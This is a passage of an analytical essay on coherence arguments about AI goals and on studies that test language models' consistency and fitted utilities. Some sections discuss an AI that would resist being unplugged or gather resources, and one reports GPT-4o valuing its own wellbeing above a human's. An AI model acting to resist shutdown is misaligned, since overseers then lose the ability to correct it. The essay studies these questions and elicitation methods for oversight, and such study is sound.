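That makes coherence a real constraint, but Ngo finds that it excludes reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from a snapshot of the world whether she had succeeded, since records can be lost or falsified. A musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely believing he had played the rest.

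Besides, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip. People usually ignore such differences, but no axiom requires an AI to do so. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the general point. He recommended talking about goal-directedness instead, because it is clearly a matter of judgement.

Wentworth answers this kind of objection by specifying in advance what counts as waste. Some utility function fits Alice's fruit trades, but she ended up with fewer apples and no more oranges. We can likewise ask whether an AI gets as much money or energy as it could have, without asking whether some utility function fits its behavior. Judged by energy, the twitching robot does badly because it drains its battery and gets nothing in return. That gives the robot no reason to change unless it wants the energy for something. But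 its owner may well have a use for the energy and could replace the robot.

### A force towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two replies to Shah. The first is that coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely than others, even if it rules none out.

Her second reply is that an agent can look coherent without being so. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally gives up everything except evenings to save $1. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. These choices can look coherent if we suppose that the assistant wanted to perform exactly that series of actions. But if it is driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it would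 have a reason to change that it wouldn't have if it merely liked the series.

Grace compares two parked cars to explain what it means for preferences to conflict when behaviour doesn't show it. In one, a couple are happily talking. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle the argument.

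An incoherent agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. Grace expects reform to produce an agent like the old one but with less internal conflict. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. The reformed agent would also pursue its goals more effectively, just as a company makes more progress under one chief executive than under three who take turns and disagree about everything. An AI that starts out caring about money or clicks is therefore unlikely to become an agent content just to twitch.

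The pressure toward coherence can't be overwhelming, since people still make the incoherent choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Some odd preferences are also coherent, so the agent has no internal conflict to resolve. For example, an agent can coherently value red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. But an owner who would never pay more than $13 will want to change the agent once it pays more than that on a Tuesday.

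Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comments on her essay, Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means being drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could explain how an agent moves from weak goals to strong ones. He had meant to argue that intelligence alone does not give an agent any goals to begin with. He thought a superintelligent system would probably care about something, but that this was less obvious than people assumed. For instance, a superintelligent version of early AI's expert systems might answer questions brilliantly without caring about anything.

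Ngo objected that Grace hadn't explained what an internal preference is. In a footnote, she defined it as a tendency to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which is a fact about behaviour. He compared utility to health points in a video game, which fall as a character takes damage until the character dies at zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and doctors might find something like them useful for triage, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

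The comparison seems to be a fair criticism of using utility functions to design an AI, but it weakens Grace's prediction less. We don't need a theory of the liver to know that an injured person will probably try to avoid further injury. Similarly, we may be able to predict that an agent will stop paying for worse gym memberships without knowing what its preferences consist of.

### Which way an incoherent agent would reform

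Grace concedes in a footnote to her essay that it isn't clear whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. She later returned to the question and found it harder than it looks.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would be willing to sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2, losing a dollar through two trades it was indifferent to. An observer with consistent values would see this as clearly wasteful, but the agent's own values imply both that a dollar is worth having and that losing one makes no difference.

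One inconsistency can spread to other preferences. If the agent also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at one of the apple's prices and two apples at the other. Grace compared this to logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. The agent could move between almost any two outcomes by combining swaps it is indifferent to. It could then find reasons to make its preferences more coherent, but also reasons to make them less coherent. Grace wasn't sure that every incoherent agent would be in this position, and she noted that people seem to become more coherent over time. She asked what would make an unfamiliar kind of mind do the same.

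One possible answer is that an agent doesn't act on everything its preferences imply. Suppose a purchasing program compares its total spending with its total stock every month, and gives that review more weight than any single trade. It will detect the missing dollar and adjust its price for apples. A program that gave more weight to single trades would have no such reason to adjust. So an agent's response to its own incoherence depends on how it makes decisions, which the axioms don't specify.

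Outside pressure is easier to explain because the people applying it have their own values. The program's owner wants the dollar back and will correct the program even if the program is indifferent. A business that uses a better program will have more money to expand. These pressures push an AI towards whatever its owner values or whatever helps the AI survive in the market, so they may well change both what the AI wants and how consistently it wants it.

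### What the system has to want

The claim that incoherent agents waste what they value is true of agents with inconsistent prices or circular preferences, at least if they care more about the overall result than about each separate trade. It isn't true of every agent that has incomplete preferences or violates continuity. The claim that capable systems won't waste what they value is true only as a tendency, which should be strongest where the waste is frequent and large. Together, the two claims give us some reason to expect a capable AI with goals to pursue them consistently.

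Coherence requirements don't give us reason to expect that an AI will gather resources or resist shutdown, since the twitching robot also maximises a utility function. Bales points out that to predict such behaviour we would need to know something about the AI's utility function and its credences. That is a serious problem for the argument, which was appealing because it seemed to require no knowledge of what the AI wanted. He suggests that we might learn something from current training methods, or from a general reason to expect simple utility functions. Shah likewise expects that an AI with an explicitly programmed utility function would usually be goal-directed, because people could write down only a fairly simple one.

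The scope of the utility function also matters. Bales considers an AI that gets 1 unit of utility for every chess game anyone wins, anywhere and at any time, with no upper limit. Such an AI would always have a use for more computers and time, as Omohundro feared. A robot that wanted only to win this afternoon's game could be just as coherent. It would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it before the game ended, but no reason to care what happened to it afterwards.

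## The view that coherence is a useful check but not a replacement

Coherence requirements can expose some of an AI system's mistakes even if they can't reveal what it wants. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* uses them for this limited purpose. Most earlier tests of language models checked selected consequences of rationality, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. A model could pass several of these tests and still break a rule that nobody had thought to check. A test built on a representation theorem avoids this problem, because a model passes only if its answers satisfy everything the axioms require of them. A computer can also generate the test problems easily.

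### Three tests and their scores

To test a model's probabilities, a researcher asks it how likely each of several logically connected events is, such as rain in Boston, rain in New York and rain in at least one of them. The score is the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, a bettor limited to one $1 ticket in total can sell the forecaster half a ticket on each outcome for 30 cents each. The bettor collects 60 cents, pays out 50 cents whatever the weather and keeps 10 cents, so the arbitrage profit is 0.1. It is zero only when the probabilities are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar used this score on stock-market forecasts.

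To test preferences, the researcher gives the model a budget, asks what it would buy, and repeats the question at other prices. Afriat's theorem determines whether any utility function fits the purchases, but a pass or fail result treats a tiny conflict like a huge one. Andrews therefore uses the critical cost efficiency index, a measure Afriat introduced in 1973. In the earlier example, the assistant had $8 a day, and its fruit purchases conflicted because each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $7. The index is calculated by counting a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than some fraction of the budget. Once that fraction drops below 7/8, a $7 basket is no longer affordable and the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.875, and the penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.125.

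That penalty isn't necessarily the share of the budget the assistant wasted. Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised common interpretations of the index. The index can also equal 1 when purchases conflict, if a basket costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties vanishingly unlikely.

The remaining test uses Echenique and Saito's theorem to cover beliefs and preferences together. The agent described earlier bought 12 rain dollars and 7 dry ones the first time, then 2 rain dollars and 7 dry ones. It bought more of the expensive kind each time, so no single credence in rain fits its purchases. Andrews measures the conflict by how much the larger amounts must shrink before they no longer count as larger. Multiplying the 12 rain dollars by 7/12 reduces them to 7, the same as the dry ones, which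 removes the evidence of a high credence in rain. The score is therefore 7/12, or about 0.58, and the penalty is about 0.42. If the agent had bought almost equal amounts the first time, the penalty would have been close to zero. So this penalty measures how lopsided the conflicting purchases were, whereas the index for fruit baskets depends on the baskets' cost. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had run such a test on a language model.

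A bad score on this last test may not be a fault. The test penalises ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. A hospital might want its AI system to have this preference, so that it chooses a drug with well-studied side effects over a new one with the same expected benefit. Andrews accepts that someone has to choose which axioms to enforce, and points to weaker axioms that allow such caution.

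### Questions that people can't grade

Checks of this kind are most attractive when a model may outperform the people evaluating it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting past the group stage. If the model gives a lower figure, at least one of its forecasts is wrong, but the check can't determine which.

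The first tests used chess, where programs have long been better than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating shouldn't change. In 0.6 percent of 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, it changed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at zero. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases, and an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many.

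The same approach works where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. We can tell that something is wrong without deciding who deserves bail. But a model that refused bail to everyone would pass this test, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no inconsistencies "does not mean an absence of bugs".

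Removing one kind of contradiction may leave others in place. When GPT-4 was instructed to answer every forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of questions on which the two probabilities added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8 fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. But large violations of Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A, rose from 58.8 to 68.6 percent.

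### Why consistency can predict accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves more are also less accurate. They ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight language models, using questions from prediction markets and news articles about events after the models' training data ended. They then correlated how much each forecaster contradicted itself with its Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

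| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A, B given A, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the middle row requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability that both happen. It predicted accuracy very well. The negation check also predicted accuracy very well on one set of questions, but on the other set, better scores on the check went with lower accuracy.

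Some of the correlation exists because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. But there is a more direct reason to expect a connection. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is off by e₁ and its credence in no rain is off by e₂, where each error is the credence minus the truth (1 or 0). Its Brier score splits into two parts:

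(e₁² + e₂²) / 2 = (e₁ + e₂)² / 4 + (e₁ − e₂)² / 4

The sum e₁ + e₂ is the amount by which the two credences miss adding up to 1, so anyone can calculate the first part before the weather arrives, but the second only afterward. If a forecaster's errors are mostly random noise, the two parts tend to be equally large, and the first is a good guide to the second. But if the forecaster is confidently and consistently wrong, the errors cancel in the sum and the check detects nothing.

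Even when a forecaster is incoherent, its contradictions may account for only a tiny part of its error. If it gives rain a credence of 0.6 and no rain a credence of 0.5, its Brier score on a rainy day is 0.205, of which the contradiction accounts for 0.0025. That would explain why repairing contradictions helped so little when Paleka and colleagues tried it. They built a forecaster that put several related questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjusted the answers until they agreed. It contradicted itself less on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or predict events any better.

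A forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation check but fails the check on A and B, because half of a half is a quarter. This may partly explain why the second check predicts accuracy so much better. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. They also warn that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better, and passing would then no longer correlate with accuracy.

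Consistency checks can also find errors that calibration, the usual measure of a forecaster, misses. Calibration compares probabilities with how often events happen, so about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability should occur. A model could be well calibrated on each type of question and still put the chance that a drug works at 0.7 and the chance that it doesn't at 0.6. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on items with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. This showed that Jev's probabilities for single labels were too high on average, even without the correct labels. The researchers would have needed the correct labels to learn which ones Jev overrates.

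### Searching for truth inside a model

A model's answers could be perfectly consistent and still be lies. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to get around this by applying the consistency requirement to a model's internal activity. They reasoned that if a model internally represents whether a statement is true, that representation must take opposite values for the statement and its negation, and that few other internal features would.

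Their method, contrast-consistent search, begins with pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers feed both versions to the model and record the activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the words themselves don't give the game away. Then they train a simple probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. The training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

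[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" version and 0.2 to the "no" version, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy that term, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. So the probes weren't just predicting what the model would write. But the loss treats true and false symmetrically,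 so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which of the probe's two groups to call "true", though they also describe a way to do this without answers, using statements joined by "and".

But many things besides truth come in opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of dividing the questions into two groups yields a probe with zero loss. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for every question with an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the answers depend only on the number of letters. They also proved that one can alter any probe to give any answers without changing its loss.

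These proofs don't show whether training would find such a probe, but in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues it often did. They took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Many of the probes then sorted the reviews perfectly by that last word and did no better than chance on whether the reviewer had liked the film. When the text mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, worked examples showed that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, even though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers that training had started from.

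The consistency requirement may have contributed little to the method's results. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, does not use the requirement. Applied to the same pairs, it reached 70.1 percent in the original tests, about a point less than contrast-consistent search, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods mostly agreed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper that proposes a repair, says contrast-consistent search assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction step removes the difference between "yes" and "no".

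### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that does much more to narrow down the answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

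score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. The parameter α sets its weight.

Two pairs of claims illustrate this. The first pair is the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty, and its reverse. The second is the claim that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and its reverse. Logically, exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The model's understanding of "harmless" must then make it likely that the claims favouring honesty and correct code are both true.

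Trying every labelling of thousands of examples would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds likeliest in light of the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid settling too soon on a bad set. Wen and colleagues then used the finished labels to train versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. These are the percentages of test questions that the resulting models got right:

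| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | Contrast-consistent search | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | not tested | 80.5 |

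The supplied labels were the benchmarks' own answers, except in the comparison of replies, where crowdworkers provided them. On the blog posts, people scored only about 60 percent, so the method elicited an ability that human labellers lacked and couldn't have taught. Wen and colleagues also used a version of it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the scores measure how well the assistant met that model's standards.

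The method fails when the model has no reason to group the examples the way the researcher wants. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. The resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses, because making them consistent with each other could not reveal what the reader liked.

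Wen and colleagues also tried removing the penalty for contradictions. The results became only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions, but on the comparison of replies, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the logical rules mainly prevent this uniform labeling.

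### What chooses among the answers that remain

Logical consistency leaves a lot undecided. One hundred yes-or-no questions and their negations make 200 statements, and there are 2<sup>200</sup> ways to label them true or false. Requiring opposite labels for each question and its negation eliminates almost all of these, but 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, remain, and every one of the hundred questions could still be answered either way.

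Adding related questions would reduce the number of candidates further, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules could isolate what a model believes. A model that predicts human writing well probably has to represent what astrologers, political parties and famous people believe. Those beliefs are about as consistent as anyone's, so a probe that found them would pass the additional tests too. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough candidates for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many.

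In Internal Coherence Maximization, the pretrained model determines which labels are chosen. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea into a theory that also covers debate between models and training on a model's own answers. It defines coherence differently, as the probability the pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviours taken together. Maximising this probability means choosing the labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The paper therefore classes the whole process as semi-supervised, even though the last step uses no labels. This helps explain the good results, but it also suggests that a misconception found throughout the training data could come out as the most coherent answer.

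Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well such methods work when truth isn't the most prominent pattern in the data. They didn't run Internal Coherence Maximization, but they did test contrast-consistent search and a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 2 points when the tense of a solution was changed. On a set of politicians' statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

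Real data may also contain very few examples of what the researcher is looking for. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell safe command sequences from malicious ones after training on sets in which at least 99 percent were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50 percent. No method that relied on those sets scored above 75 percent. The best result, 87 percent, came from a probe trained instead on labelled examples of a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. The same approach scored only 67 percent on a smaller model.

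That suggests using a few easy questions with known answers to pick out the right pattern, then using consistency to extend it to hard questions. Canavan and colleagues tried several such combinations, which helped in some cases but not reliably. They knew this only because they had kept the correct answers to the test questions. Someone using these methods to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no such answers, and might not learn that the method had failed until the damage was done.

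## Do the choices of current models fit a single utility function?

Coherence requirements can reveal what a language model prefers only if its choices are at least roughly coherent. The best-known study found that a utility function fits the choices of large models well, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. Later studies with stricter tests found contradictions in almost every model they tested. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different kinds of choices and counted violations differently.

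### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 percent, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select about 9,000, favouring pairs where the preference seemed close and outcomes that had rarely come up.

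They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies each time the question comes up. It follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is therefore

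Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1, and the model should pick the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

The averages form a single ranking, so this method has to treat any cycle in a model's choices as noise. It also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes vary independently. That would be false of a model that sometimes answered as an environmentalist would, because its utilities for a carbon tax and for the discovery of a new species would rise together.

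The main measure of fit is how often the utilities predict which option a model picks more often in pairs not used in the fitting. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, this was 92.0 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated random chooser. To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how likely a model's choices among three randomly drawn outcomes were to form a cycle. This probability was below 1 percent for the largest models, compared with 25 percent if each choice were made by coin toss.

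Completeness is harder to measure with forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence, meaning how consistently it chose the same outcome when given the same pair repeatedly, and found that it rose with capability, to 90.3 percent for GPT-4o. But a model that couldn't compare two outcomes might still choose the same one every time.

The fit was better in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between fit and scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate the utility of lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. The gap shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank as scores rose when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility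 of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

However, more capable models did not come closer to the textbook ideal in every respect. When Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and another sum 1 to 60 months later, the more capable models' choices were closer to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in people. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $1,200 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, but switch to the $1,000 a year later, when it is available immediately. Its choices on any given day can fit a utility function, but that function changes over time.

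GPT-4o's utilities were similar across seven languages, and they stayed similar when the options had different labels or the question contained typing errors. In larger models, a probe could predict the model's choices from its internal activity almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The utilities of different companies' models grew more alike as the models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. We would also expect this convergence if the models were all reporting what a typical writer of that data would prefer.

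The 92 percent figure partly reflects easy questions. Mazeika and colleagues drew the test pairs at random, and many random pairs have an obvious answer, such as a kayak versus an asteroid impact. A model could get nearly all of these right and still contradict itself on closer choices, such as a kayak versus a horse.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely noticed finding concerned how GPT-4o valued people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of various numbers of lives in each country and fitted a curve to each:

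U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a similar comparison of years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

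These ratios are hard to interpret as trades that GPT-4o would make, because the utility curves are logarithmic. A large exchange rate can come from a slight preference between countries if the slope is low, meaning that the number of lives barely affects the model's choices. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference in b of 2.3 when the slope is 1, but only 0.23 when the slope is 0.1. If the standard deviations are again 0.6 and 0.8, a model with a difference of 0.23 would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 percent of the time.

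Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the questions also let each model assume its own background facts, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may attach little value to news of a cure. They found little distortion from this in practice. Still, a model might associate lives in Pakistan and the United States with different emergencies, and prefer to hear that the worse one had ended.

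Despite these objections, GPT-4o's answers did favour some countries over others. A model that answered at random or always picked the first option wouldn't produce those differences. But the answers don't establish that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, which also depends on whether it acts on these utilities outside the questionnaire.

### Value ladders

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't test whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether they do by making small changes to the options. Suppose a model would rather have a mild recession than lose a national park. It should also prefer an even milder recession to losing the park. If it doesn't, and it agrees that the milder recession is better, its preferences form a cycle.

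The test used outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, turned each outcome into a "value ladder" of seven statements: the original, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then checked the order of the steps, and only 100 of 146 ladders passed. The model under test chose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options swapped in half the trials. For each ladder and alternative, the share of trials in which the model chose the step forms a seven-point curve, which should never fall as the steps get better.

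When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare the steps of a ladder with one another, the models chose the better step 97.3 percent of the time on average. But 40.5 percent of the curves fell at least once. Since the models could nearly always tell which step was better, unclear ladders can't explain most of these failures.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, usually helped. These are the percentages of curves that never fell, for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways:

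| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Size mattered less. Mini did best of the three OpenAI models with or without reasoning, though it is larger than Nano and smaller than the standard GPT-5.4. Llama-3.1-8B, a far less capable model from Meta, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly above the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one. Three sizes from one company are weak evidence against the trend across 23 models in *Utility Engineering*, but other evidence on scale is also mixed.

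The scores also varied by subject. With reasoning off, an average of 68 percent of curves for ladders about life and species never fell, compared with 40 percent for religion and 38 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are sharper on religion and freedom. But the set contained only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, so a few awkward sentences could explain the differences.

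### How often a noisy chooser would fail

Ajayi and colleagues write that a coherent model should score nearly 100 percent. A coherent model without noise would, but one that sometimes makes random errors could score much lower. Suppose a model's chances of picking each of the seven steps over some alternative are 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent, which Ajayi and colleagues give as an example of a curve that passes. If a researcher estimated each chance from 20 independent trials, the estimated curve would dip at some point, and so fail, about 60 percent of the time. The tested models failed only 40.5 percent of the time.

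Random variation between trials can't be the main explanation, though. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives its most probable answer instead of picking words partly at random. Ten repetitions of a question should therefore produce nearly the same answer each time, and most win rates were indeed near 0 or 1. The noise must come mostly from the wording. Each step is a different sentence, and a model may react to a phrase in one of them in a way unrelated to how good the outcome is.

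One of the study's trend measures compares each curve with the closest curve that moves in only one direction, and scores the match from 0 to 1. A curve with win rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1 and 1 fails the strict test because it dips at the fourth step, but scores 0.92 on this measure. The average score across all models was 0.932. If every curve that passed the strict test scored 1, the failing curves must have averaged about 0.83. A steadily falling curve would also score 1, but average win rates generally rose with the steps.

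Ajayi and colleagues also found a statistically reliable trend in the choices across the steps for 77.2 percent of the curves. For 95.1 percent of ladders, knowing the step improved predictions of held-out choices. Most failures therefore look like dips in a curve that otherwise rises, which a coherent chooser would produce if the wording sometimes misled it.

Such a dip is still a real contradiction. If a model reliably prefers the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to some alternative, and that alternative to the fifth, someone could charge it for each trade around the cycle and leave it where it started. The model's owner would lose that money even though the contradiction comes from an unlucky phrase.

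The strict test can also be too lenient. A model that always picked the first option would win half the trials at every step, and its flat curves would all pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its curves were flat, and only 58.0 percent showed a reliable trend. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning increased the share of curves that never fell but reduced the share with a reliable trend, so some of the improvement may come from curves that became flat. A version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training had the lowest strict score, 10.1 percent, even though its curves scored 0.964 for moving in one direction. Ajayi and colleagues used that model's word probabilities instead of its written answers, so it probably failed because of tiny dips that 20 trials would not have detected.

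### Several rankings instead of one

Goldstein predicted that a language model might contain several rankings and contradict itself when its answers come from different ones. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for evidence of this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven openly available models four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. The models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Every pair was tested repeatedly, with four versions of the instructions and both orders of the options.

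If a model ranks items by a single utility function, and the same kind of random noise affects every item independently, its choices must follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The model must therefore pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

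Chawla and colleagues simulated how large the apparent violations of this rule would be if they came only from chance. The real violations were larger for nearly every model and task. They were still too large to come only from chance when the team compared only answers to the same instructions with the options in the same order.

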